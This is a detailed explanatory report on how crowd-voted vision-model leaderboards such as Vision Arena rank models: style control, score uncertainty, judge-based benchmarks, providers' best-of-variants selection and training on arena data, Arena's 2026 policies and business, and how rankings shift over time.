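Chou and colleagues also tried adding the number of named people, places and things in an answer, as a measure of how specific it is. The count had its largest effect, 0.25, on recognition questions, where it mattered more than length. This makes sense because someone who asks what a building is wants a name. But the count includes wrong names, so a model that guesses specific names would also benefit.

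Several models changed rank when Chou and colleagues applied style control to the vision ranking. InternVL2, a downloadable model, fell from 9th to 11th overall and lost three places in both captioning and humour. Reka Flash fell from 11th to 14th, while Claude 3 Haiku rose from 12th to 10th and MiniCPM from 15th to 13th. Answer lengths fit this pattern. On a set of 500 test prompts, InternVL2 averaged 515 tokens and Claude 3 Haiku only 155. GPT-4o also overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp for first place, though the two had been practically tied.

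Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models on the text leaderboard, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

The adjusted scores do not measure correctness. Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational and that good answers may be long for a good reason. Working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and also more likely to be right, so style control may take away credit the model deserved. Style can also still affect the adjusted scores, because the method corrects only for the features researchers have thought to include. For example, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone.

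The size of the adjustment is still useful to a buyer. Arena publishes the history of its text, vision, search and document tables both with and without style control. If a model ranks several places higher without style control, some of its votes probably came from length and formatting, which don't help a firm that needs the model to return only a number.

### Different winners in different categories and languages

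A single overall rank also hides differences between kinds of questions. These are some of the ranks among the 17 models in Chou and colleagues' data, before style control:

| Model | Overall | Captioning | Reading text | Humour | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
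| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 14 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 15 | 16 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp led overall and in English, but GPT-4o led in Chinese and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Russian. GPT-4o was also first on reading text, coding and diagrams. InternVL2's rank varied the most, from 4th in Chinese to 14th in Russian.

Some of this movement is noise. InternVL2 took part in 1,683 battles. If those battles followed the usual mix of languages, about 130 were in Chinese and 180 in Russian, which by the rough formula gives margins of error of about 60 and 50 points. On the overall table, 102 points separate 9th place from 4th, and 67 separate 9th from 14th. So InternVL2 was probably better liked in Chinese than in Russian, but its exact rank in each language is uncertain. The swaps among the top three are even weaker evidence, because only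 29 points separated those models overall.

Most other languages have too little data to support any conclusion. German, for example, had 504 battles spread over 17 models. A firm with German delivery notes would have to assume that the models' order in English also holds in German, and the Chinese and Russian results are a reason to doubt that.

### Two automatic imitations of an arena

A new model may need days or weeks to collect enough votes, so Lu et al. and Chou et al. each built an automatic substitute. Each substitute uses 500 prompts from the team's own arena and a judge model in place of human voters.

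WildVision, Lu and colleagues' arena, was much smaller than Chatbot Arena. It collected 8,076 votes in 102 days and ranked 22 models. In its benchmark, WildVision-Bench, GPT-4o compares each model's answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet and rates it on a five-point scale from much better to much worse. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with WildVision's own votes.

Chou and colleagues built VisionArena-Bench in a similar way. They kept only English conversations with a single question, grouped them by topic using CLIP vectors of the image and text, and drew evenly from every group. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the reference answers. GPT-4o judges each pair twice, with the answers in swapped positions, so that a preference for whichever answer comes first should cancel out. A Bradley-Terry model then converts these judgments into scores.

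For the same 16 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's vision table of 23 October 2024 was 0.97 for VisionArena-Bench and 0.80 for WildVision-Bench. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.97 means that a model's rank in the benchmark typically differs from its rank in the table by about one place, and 0.80 means about three.

This comparison favors VisionArena-Bench, because its prompts come from the site whose ranking it is supposed to match. A fairer comparison for its 0.97 is the 0.94 that WildVision-Bench achieved against the ranking from its own site. Chou and colleagues report no test of VisionArena-Bench against WildVision's votes, where it might also have scored lower.

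The drop from 0.94 to 0.80 matters more to someone choosing a model. Differences between the sets of models may explain part of it, but the questions also differed. WildVision's users asked mostly about entertainment, such as games and films, and its common topics included detailed descriptions of cartoon dogs. Only a third of the images in its chats were unique, compared with 62% in VisionArena's. If a benchmark built from one group's questions about images is this much less accurate at predicting another group's votes, there is little reason to expect it to be better at predicting how models will handle one firm's paperwork.

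The judge also adds some uncertainty. Lu and colleagues compared an earlier judge, GPT-4V, with their voters and found that it agreed with them about 78% of the time when it had to choose left or right, but only 57% of the time when it could also call a tie or reject both answers. It was particularly poor at recognizing when both answers were bad. The choice of reference model can also affect the ranking. In VisionArena-Bench, GPT-4o came first when the reference was GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp came first when it was Claude 3 Sonnet. The top two were within the margin of error of each other both times.

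A training experiment by Chou and colleagues gives a clearer sign that pleasing voters and answering correctly are different skills. They trained Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a downloadable model from Meta, on 100,000 VisionArena conversations with strong models. The resulting model scored 56.9 on WildVision-Bench, compared with 47.2 for Meta's own instruction-trained version. But it scored only 43.0 on MMMU, a benchmark of university exam questions, where Meta's version scored 50.7, so a buyer who looked only at WildVision-Bench would have chosen the model that got more exam questions wrong.

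### Newer data and narrower tables

Arena has far more users than it did in 2024. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. There seems to be no public release of recent image conversations on the scale of VisionArena, so it is hard to know what those users now ask about images.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* offers the closest substitute, an analysis of 140,000 text conversations from April to July 2025. Difficult prompts made up 37% of them and coding prompts 26%. Both shares had risen, while those of creative writing and maths had fallen. The share labelled as instruction following also fell sharply, but mostly because LMArena had switched to a stricter labelling model. The effects of length and formatting on votes stayed fairly stable. If image users changed in the same way, Vision Arena now contains harder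 questions than it did in 2024, and its voters still prefer long answers.

Arena also publishes vision rankings by category, such as captioning or creative writing. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that a category table uses the same method as the overall one but includes only the conversations in that category. A category table matches a buyer's task more closely but has fewer votes, which widens the margin of error. In the overall vision table of March 2026, the 14th-place model had 3,798 votes and a margin of 11 points. Its margin would be about 14 points in a category with 60% of the votes. In a category with a tenth of the votes, it would be roughly 35 points, more than half the 65-point gap between first and twentieth place on the overall table.

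Other leaderboards are based on their own battles. One is Image-to-WebDev, which Arena opened on 15 April 2026 for people who want a model to turn a picture of a web page into a working one. According to 0dev's *Code Arena Launches Image-to-WebDev Leaderboard for AI Code Generation*, voters compare the results that two anonymous models produce from a screenshot. Voters can at least see whether the page looks like the picture, though a good-looking page may still have bad code behind it.

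Document Arena, the closest of these tables to the wholesale firm's task, opened on 3 March 2026. Its battles are about PDF files that visitors upload. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) suggests using Document Arena to summarise the files, extract insights or ask questions. Soon after the launch, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tied for second place.

On the vision table of 13 March, by contrast, Anthropic's best model was only 26th. Arena didn't add Claude Sonnet 4.6 to that table until 31 March, so the two tables weren't ranking the same models, and the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's models were good with documents but poor with other images. Anyone comparing a company's places on two tables should first check that both included the same models from that company.

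Even Document Arena doesn't closely match the firm's task. Many of the PDFs people want summarised are probably long, cleanly typed reports, and a model can do well on those without being able to tell which of two handwritten totals the driver crossed out.

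## How providers can raise an arena score without a better model

A company with ten versions of a new model can enter all of them in an arena under codenames, see how they score and release only the winner. The winner's score will then probably be too high, even if every vote is honest and the site makes no mistakes. A company can also train its models on arena conversations, or enter a version made to please voters and release a different one.

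In 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that such practices had distorted Chatbot Arena's rankings in favour of a few large companies. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of the paper but later changed some of its rules. Several authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete with those companies' models on the site. The Cohere connection gave the team data that outsiders couldn't get and a reason to want different rules.

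### Picking the luckiest variant

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a company tests in an arena under an anonymous label. Suppose a company tests ten private variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1200. Because the number of votes is limited, each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1215. The chance that all ten do is

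$$0.933^{10} \approx 0.50$$

so there is an even chance that the best one scores 1215 or more. On average, the best score is 15.4 points too high.

For *N* equally good variants with a standard error of σ, the expected excess is

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, d\big[\Phi(x)^N\big]$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that one draw from a standard normal distribution falls below *x*, and its *N*th power is the chance that all *N* draws do. With a standard error of 10 points, the formula gives these results:

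| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

The first few extra variants matter most. Going from one variant to five adds more than going from five to 50.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic. A model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing on Arena, has a standard error of about 11 points. In February 2026, only 12 points separated first and second place on Vision Arena, so chance variation of this size could decide which model leads.

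The excess shrinks after the release because new votes aren't biased towards the chosen variant. If 1,000 private votes put the model 15 points too high and Arena combined them with 1,000 new votes, the expected excess would fall to about 7.5 points. With 9,000 new votes, it would fall to 1.5. But a company usually announces its model's rank at launch, when the excess is largest.

### When the variants really differ

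In practice, a company's variants aren't equally good. Suppose the true scores of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of the ten comes out about 34 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points come from luck, and the other 27 come from a real difference in how much voters like the variants.

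*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's objections to the paper's simulation, draws the same distinction and argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This is a good argument if the variant voters like best is also the best for the buyer, but a variant may win votes with longer captions or a friendlier tone. If voters' preferences among the ten variants were unrelated to how accurately they read delivery notes, the wholesale firm would gain nothing from those 27 points.

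Selection can also reverse the order of two companies. If a rival enters only one model, with a true score of 1220, it will probably rank below the best of the ten variants, even though it is 20 points above their average. Voters would indeed prefer the chosen variant, but the ranking would be weak evidence of which company generally makes better models.

The two sides nearly agree on the size of the luck effect. An early version of the paper put it at about 18 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, using an approximation that overestimates the effect. The exact calculation gives 14 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at 11 for the same case.

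Estimates of the gain from testing several variants differ much more when the variants themselves really differ, and the early version of the paper is inconsistent. It says once that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and twice that testing 20 raises it by about 50. The measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain, but only 27 to produce the second. The 50-point gain is more plausible for versions of a single model, and the 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives neither figure.

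LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that the simulation's result depended entirely on this choice. The objection is fair, because the researchers couldn't see the scores of other companies' private variants and so had no good way to estimate the spread. The simulation shows that selection can matter, but its exact result shouldn't be used to correct any model's score.

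### The variants on the vision table

To find out how common private testing was, Singh and colleagues wrote a program that collected 5,864 battles from the main site between January and March 2025 and about 500 more from the vision site between 9 and 28 March. In most of these battles, the program asked the two models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the survey shouldn't have affected the rankings.

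The team found 43 private variants from Meta, 27 on the main table and 16 on the vision table. It also found ten from Google, seven from Amazon and three from OpenAI, but none from academic labs. Thirty-five private models appeared on the vision site in less than three weeks.

A model's description of itself is imperfect evidence of who made it. One vision variant, "vega", named Meta in 36 replies, but "helix" did so in only one. Some of Arena's own experimental models, which pass questions on to other models, called themselves ChatGPT. The survey also coincided with the launch of Meta's Llama 4 models, so Meta's count may be unusually high. Because Llama 4 was a family of models, the 43 variants may not all have been candidates for the same release.

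The rankings also suggest that companies were testing several versions at once. A version of Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, a version of ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini version regained it the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a company could finish two leading models in a single week.

LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the claim that Arena favoured certain companies, although Cohere had submitted some of its variants specifically for this research. Even with equal access, larger labs keep an advantage, because a small lab that can afford to train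 only one candidate can't pick the best of several.

Previews also have benefits. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Arena's users enjoy trying models before anyone else, though the scale of the testing surprised him. According to The Decoder, Arena sees it as good if testing helps companies adapt their models to millions of people's preferences.

### Two tests with Aya Vision

Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment with Aya Vision, Cohere's family of VLMs. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of the smaller model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

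Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the difference was 17 ± 30 points. Two identical models with margins this wide should differ by about 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and called the result ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the paper's main point. A company that can keep the lower score private can publish the higher one, and readers who look only at ranks will think its model is four places better.

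The second test used two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their intervals also overlap, but the difference is 38 ± 34 points, so voters probably preferred the second version. This test is closer to what a company does before a launch, when it has to choose among several good candidates. A single pair isn't enough to estimate how many points such a choice usually adds.

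### Unequal shares of battles and data

When a model appears in more battles, its maker gets more examples of what users ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI, the two companies with the most arena data, each received about a fifth of the total. With about 3 million votes and two models per battle, a fifth is roughly 1.2 million conversations. The paper estimates that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7% of the data.

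Some of the difference came from how often Arena selected each model. On its busiest day in the survey, one Google model took part in 34% of the sampled battles, while the only model from Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. These are each company's highest daily rates, so they have the same bias as the best score among many variants. Google had far more models in the survey and so more chances of an unusually high day, but chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

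LMArena says it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. It also disputes a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. That figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are free to download but whose licences are more restrictive. Including them raises the share to 40.9%.

Providers also collect more data by testing more private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of arena prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that serves its own model through an API also receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's machines could request only 20% of the data involving it.

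Retirement also affected the balance between proprietary and open-weight models. Arena's code listed 47 retired models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, including 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight ones. The gap isn't large, and some of it may reflect which models were old or weak. Arena's failure to announce most of these retirements was a clearer fault, because readers couldn't tell which models were still being tested on new questions.

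### Training on arena conversations

Access to past questions is valuable partly because questions recur. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Even when the wording changes, a developer can learn which subjects come up and what kinds of answers people expect. This resembles contamination of fixed benchmarks, except that the developer only partly knows what the future questions will be.

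To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Arena conversations made up 0% of the training examples for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks. All three copies received the same amount of training.

The team then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tested the models on MMLU, an exam benchmark.

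| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which the paper reports as a 112% relative gain. Exam scores fell slightly. If the judge's preferences matched those of arena voters, the higher win rate would be worth about 200 Arena points.

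LMArena objected that the experiment couldn't show a 112% gain in Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a judge model, with no human votes. The NeurIPS abstract describes the result more carefully than the early version, as a gain on ArenaHard.

The flat MMLU score also doesn't rule out real improvements in other conversations. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires in its first, much longer stage of training, and a short round of training on conversations rarely adds much of it. The arena data may also just have been better training material than the examples it replaced. A more convincing test would have measured the three models on questions from users of a different site.

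The experiment used only text, but Chou and colleagues' training experiment with VisionArena conversations suggests the same is true for images. The risk for the wholesale firm is that a provider has improved its model on the captions, jokes and homework that arena users bring, without making it any better at reading creased delivery notes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A provider can also release a different model from the one that earned the score. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the model made public after the 27 private tests entered the leaderboard in second place.

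The ranked version was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles so that people could judge the answers themselves, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policy.

A firm that chose Maverick for its rank and then downloaded it would have been using a model with no arena score. More votes would only have measured the wrong model more precisely. Comparing the exact name on the leaderboard with the name of the model on offer is a quick check, and words such as "experimental" or "preview" are a reason to look further.

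### The rules in 2026

Companies can still test several private variants. Under Arena's policy as of late October 2026, an unreleased model stays on the site until it has enough votes or the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the company the results privately.

If the company later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it planned to do this only when a company tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model a company tested anonymously, but has no stated minimum number of votes.

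Another rule addresses the problem with Maverick. A company can offer a model on Arena shortly before its public release and receive a preliminary score, but it has to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. It must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If Arena finds that the versions differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference, so the rule depends partly on the company's honesty.

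Arena's changelog shows that on 24 June 2026 the site replaced qwen3.7-plus-preview with qwen3.7-plus on its vision table, so a buyer could see a score for the later version under its own name.

Singh and colleagues had made five main recommendations. Arena has adopted parts of some of them:

| Recommendation | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | No for unreleased models. Once testing of a public model begins, its maker can't stop it |
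| Set a public limit on variants per company | No. The only stated limit is the system's capacity |
| Set clear criteria for retiring models | Partly. The policy gives examples of reasons, but no exact thresholds |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty most | No. Public models typically have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| Disclose all tested and retired models and how often each appears | Partly. There is a public list of retired models, but no requirement to list private variants |

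The most important omission is the number of variants a company tested, which Arena doesn't require it to disclose. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 20 could allow for some luck in its first score. The preliminary label is still useful, because a buyer who sees it knows to wait for more votes.

The 30 April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a provider choose a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. These instructions could make answers longer or friendlier without changing the model, and a firm that used the model without them would get different answers. The October version no longer mentions this option.

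### Arena's business

Arena became a company in April 2025, the same month as the Llama 4 launch. By early 2026 it had raised $250 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins, according to The Next Web (2026).

Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks. Its January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, says it sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. The service started in September 2025, and by December its annualised revenue was more than $30 million. That figure roughly tripled in the next six months.

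Arena has a conflict of interest because it depends on large AI companies for revenue while deciding how to test and rank their models. None of the evidence here shows that a paying customer has received a better score. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to keep its rankings credible, since few companies would pay for evaluations that nobody trusted.

The paid service may, however, widen differences in access to data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that customers receive samples of the user feedback behind their results. Arena also shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. A large lab can therefore learn about voters' preferences in more ways than a university group that only downloads the public datasets.

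Developers may soon need fewer human votes to choose among their variants. Arena launched AutoEvals in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEvals ranks models using reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, based on millions of Arena users' preferences. If developers can run AutoEvals on unreleased models, they could compare hundreds of variants before entering one in the arena. Luck would then add little to the final score, because that score would come from new votes, but the developer would have selected the model even more heavily for pleasing arena voters.

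Outsiders can rerun the ranking on the votes Arena releases, but they can't check how many variants a company tried or what the withdrawn ones scored.

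## How often the rankings change

A firm that picks a model from a leaderboard may still be using it a year later, when the rankings are quite different. On Vision Arena, the order near the top changes within weeks, mostly because new models enter. The scores of the models already there hardly change.

### Five weeks on Vision Arena

Arena's vision table of 6 February 2026 and three later ones show how the rankings change. Between the first and the last, the number of votes grew by 6% and the number of models grew by eight.

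| | 6 February | 15 February | 20 February | 13 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 654,886 | 661,126 | 668,987 | 694,202 |
| Models | 94 | 95 | 98 | 102 |
| 1st | Gemini 3 Pro, 1289 ± 9 | Gemini 3 Pro, 1287 ± 9 | Gemini 3 Pro, 1288 ± 8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 1288 ± 8 |
| 2nd | Gemini 3 Flash, 1277 ± 9 | Gemini 3 Flash, 1276 ± 9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 1277 ± 12 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 1279 ± 10 |
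| 3rd | OpenAI model A, 1257 ± 14 | Dola Seed 2.0 Preview, 1267 ± 16 | Gemini 3 Flash, 1274 ± 9 | GPT-5.2 Chat, 1278 ± 13 |
| 4th | Gemini 3 Flash (minimal thinking), 1256 ± 10 | Gemini 3 Flash (minimal thinking), 1263 ± 10 | Dola Seed 2.0 Preview, 1263 ± 16 | Gemini 3 Flash, 1274 ± 8 |
| 5th | OpenAI model B, 1252 ± 10 | OpenAI model A, 1251 ± 12 | Gemini 3 Flash (minimal thinking), 1262 ± 10 | Gemini 3 Flash (minimal thinking), 1261 ± 9 |

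(The names come from matching makers, prices and vote counts with CodeSOTA's list and Arena's changelog. Models A and B are two OpenAI models whose exact versions are less certain.)

Gemini 3 Flash fell from second place to fourth but lost only 3 points, and both models that passed it were new. OpenAI's model A fell further, from third to seventh, and lost 5 points. Three of the four models that overtook it had joined the leaderboard since 6 February. The other, Gemini 3 Flash with minimal thinking, had been one point behind it and was now nine ahead.

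The rankings change more over longer periods. In Arena's table of 6 October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place with 1241 points. By 13 March it was ninth, although its score had risen to 1248. All eight models above it were added after October.

### Which changes are larger than chance

The margin for the difference between two models is too wide for comparing one model's scores on two dates. Most of the votes behind the March score were already behind the February one, so much of the error is the same in both. If the later table keeps all the old votes and adds new ones, the margin on the change is roughly

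$$m_{\text{change}} \approx \sqrt{m_{\text{old}}^2 - m_{\text{new}}^2}$$

For example, the Moonshot model in tenth place on 6 February had a score of 1231 ± 17. By 13 March it had about three times as many votes and a score of 1242 ± 11. The margin of error on the change is the square root of 17² − 11², or 13 points, so a rise of 11 could easily be due to chance.

The scores of nine of the ten leading models on 6 February changed by no more than this formula allows, after accounting for Arena's rounding. The exception was an OpenAI model in eighth place, whose score rose from 1235 to 1240 with only about 600 more votes. That is too few to raise a score based on more than 23,000 votes by five points, so changes to the older votes or to the opponents' scores probably contributed.

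Dola Seed 2.0 Preview, from ByteDance, is a closer case. It entered Arena's table of 15 February in third place with 1267 ± 16, and by 13 March it was sixth with 1254 ± 12. The drop of 13 points exceeds the formula's margin of about 11, but scores across the whole table fell by one or two points, which leaves a drop about as large as chance would normally produce. A buyer who saw the model in third place in February would have done well to wait for more votes.

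The new order at the top is uncertain too. On Arena's March table, Gemini 3 Pro led second place by 9 ± 13 points, third by 10 ± 15 and fourth by 14 ± 11. Of these three leads, only the one over fourth place was larger than its margin of error.

### How many models join

Arena's changelog records additions to each table. Counting repeated announcements once gives these totals for the vision table in 2026:

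| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct (to the 26th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

That makes 53 entries, or a little over five a month. Thirteen appeared between 13 September and 19 October. A few entries are the same model at a second setting, such as Claude Opus 5 at "high" and "max".

The true number is higher, because the changelog is incomplete. The table grew by 23 models between 6 October 2025 and 13 March 2026, but only 15 additions appear in the log for that period. Three of the four models added after Arena's 20 February table are missing from the log. If a similar share of additions has gone unlogged since then, the true rate is around eight models a month.

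Additions also come in batches. Arena added one model on 2 July, none for the next 24 days, and then seven between 27 and 31 July. A firm that drew up its shortlist on 26 July would have missed all seven, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

### Delays between the text and vision tables

A model that accepts images may appear on the text table well before the vision table.

| Model | Added to text table, 2026 | Added to vision table, 2026 | Delay in days |
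|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 February | 31 March | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 February | 31 March | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April | 7 May | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 April | 20 April | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 June | 10 June | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 September | 13 September | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 September | 13 September | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 September | 9 October | 14 |

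A shortage of votes can explain some of the delay. Between 20 February and 13 March, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gained about 130 vision votes a day and Dola Seed about 70. At 100 votes a day, a model needs ten days to reach the 1,000 that Arena requires for a listing. That doesn't explain a seven-week delay, so Arena probably began testing Claude Opus 4.6 on images late.

The same voting rate limits how precise a score can become while the model is still current. By the rough formula for evenly matched opponents, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 18,500 votes, or about six months at 100 votes a day.

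The gap is more serious for Google's models. After Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 19 February, the log lists no new Gemini model on the vision table through 26 October, although Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon all joined the text table in that period. The log omits some entries, so these models may be on the vision table anyway. A buyer should search for each candidate by name and treat a missing one as untested, because a model's absence is not evidence of how good it is.

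### Why a score moves when the model hasn't changed

A new model lowers the rank of every model below it but, on its own, barely changes the scores. In the text table, for example, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 ± 5 in IT之家's weekly report of 7 September. By 30 November it was sixth with 1504 ± 4, behind five models that hadn't been on the table in early September.

**More votes arrive.** New votes on a model correct its own score, as they did for Dola Seed. They also change the scores of models that received no new votes, because Arena refits all scores together. If model A's only battles are 100 against model B, and A won 60 of them, the fit puts A about 70 points above B. If later votes on B raise its score by 20 points, A's score also rises by 20, because A's wins now count as wins over a stronger opponent.

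With many opponents, the change in A's score is approximately a weighted average of the changes in theirs:

$$\Delta\theta_A \approx \frac{\sum_j n_j\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\Delta\theta_j}{\sum_j n_j\,p_j(1-p_j)}$$

Here *n* is the number of battles between A and opponent *j*, and *p* is A's chance of winning one. Opponents evenly matched with A therefore matter most.

The whole scale can also shift, because the votes determine only the differences between scores. OpenAI's o1 had 3,694 vision votes in both October 2025 and March, but its score rose from 1187 to 1194. GPT-4 Turbo rose by 6 points with one additional vote. Other retired models rose by similar amounts, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 7 points over the same period doesn't mean that voters came to like it more.

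A model's listed score can change a lot over time. In the first vision table, from June 2024, Chou and colleagues ranked GPT-4o first with a score of 1226. The only version available then, from May 2024, scored 1163 in March 2026. Arena changed its filters and weights in between, so the two scores are not on a common scale and the 63-point difference can't be read as a decline.

Scores can change because Arena applies new filters, weights and corrections to votes it already has. Arena introduced reweighting in July 2025, rebuilt its data pipeline in January 2026 and began including converted direct chats in May. Each change could move a score overnight, but Arena phased in the older converted chats, so their effect built up over several weeks and would have looked much like an ordinary trend.

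**Arena can discard old votes.** On 12 July 2026, Arena recomputed Claude Fable 5's scores on the vision, document, search and code tables using only votes cast since 1 July. The model had been on the vision table since 10 June, so this removed at least three weeks of votes. The text table wasn't affected. Arena gave no reason, but a change to the model behind the API could explain it.

Discarding votes changes a score and makes it less precise. Suppose the model had 1,000 votes when Arena listed it and then gained 100 a day. By 12 July it would have had 4,200 votes and a margin of error of about 10 points. About 1,100 of those votes would date from July, and counting only those would widen the margin to about 20 points.

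Votes also disappear without an announcement. Between 6 and 15 February, a Tencent model fell from 2,869 votes to 2,491, from a score of 1187 to 1176, and from 29th place to 37th. The changelog lists no change to the vision rules between those dates, so Arena may have applied an existing filter to older votes. The model had presumably done better than usual in the removed battles.

### Small differences on the text table

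IT之家's reports from November 2026 show that small changes can alter the rankings when models are close, though the reports cover Arena's text leaderboard, not Vision Arena.

In IT之家's report of 23 November, the models in seventh to tenth place scored between 1501 and 1503, with margins of error from 3 to 9 points. A week later, Claude Fable 5.2 had lost one point and swapped places with Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th with 1485 points in the 16 November report, 29th with 1482 a week later, and 27th with 1483 the week after that. Its margin of error was 8 points in both later weeks, so none of these moves is evidence that the models' relative performance changed.

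A renamed entry can be mistaken for a new model. On 23 November, Gemini 4 Neon (High) was third with 1513 points and 5,555 votes. On 30 November, IT之家 reported that Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) had debuted in third place, with 1512 points and 5,611 votes. On the front-end coding table, the xHigh entry had only three more votes than the High entry. Arena had almost certainly renamed the entry, perhaps to correct the setting.

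The top ten models on Vision Arena's March table spanned 43 points, compared with 26 on the November text table. But the vision scores had wider margins of error, so the larger spread doesn't make every rank more certain.

The leading companies also replace one another often, usually by small margins. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, found four companies within 25 points of each other on Arena in March, with Anthropic's best model first at 1503. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the text table in February, still had 1503 points in late November, but Gemini 4 Carbon was by then first, 24 points ahead of it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Claude Opus 4.6 in about 53 of 100 battles with a winner.

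### Open leaderboards go out of date differently

On a fixed benchmark, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are tested. A score on the OpenVLM Leaderboard stays the same until someone reruns the model or changes the prompts, the scoring rules or the set of benchmarks. New entries can still push the model down the ranking.

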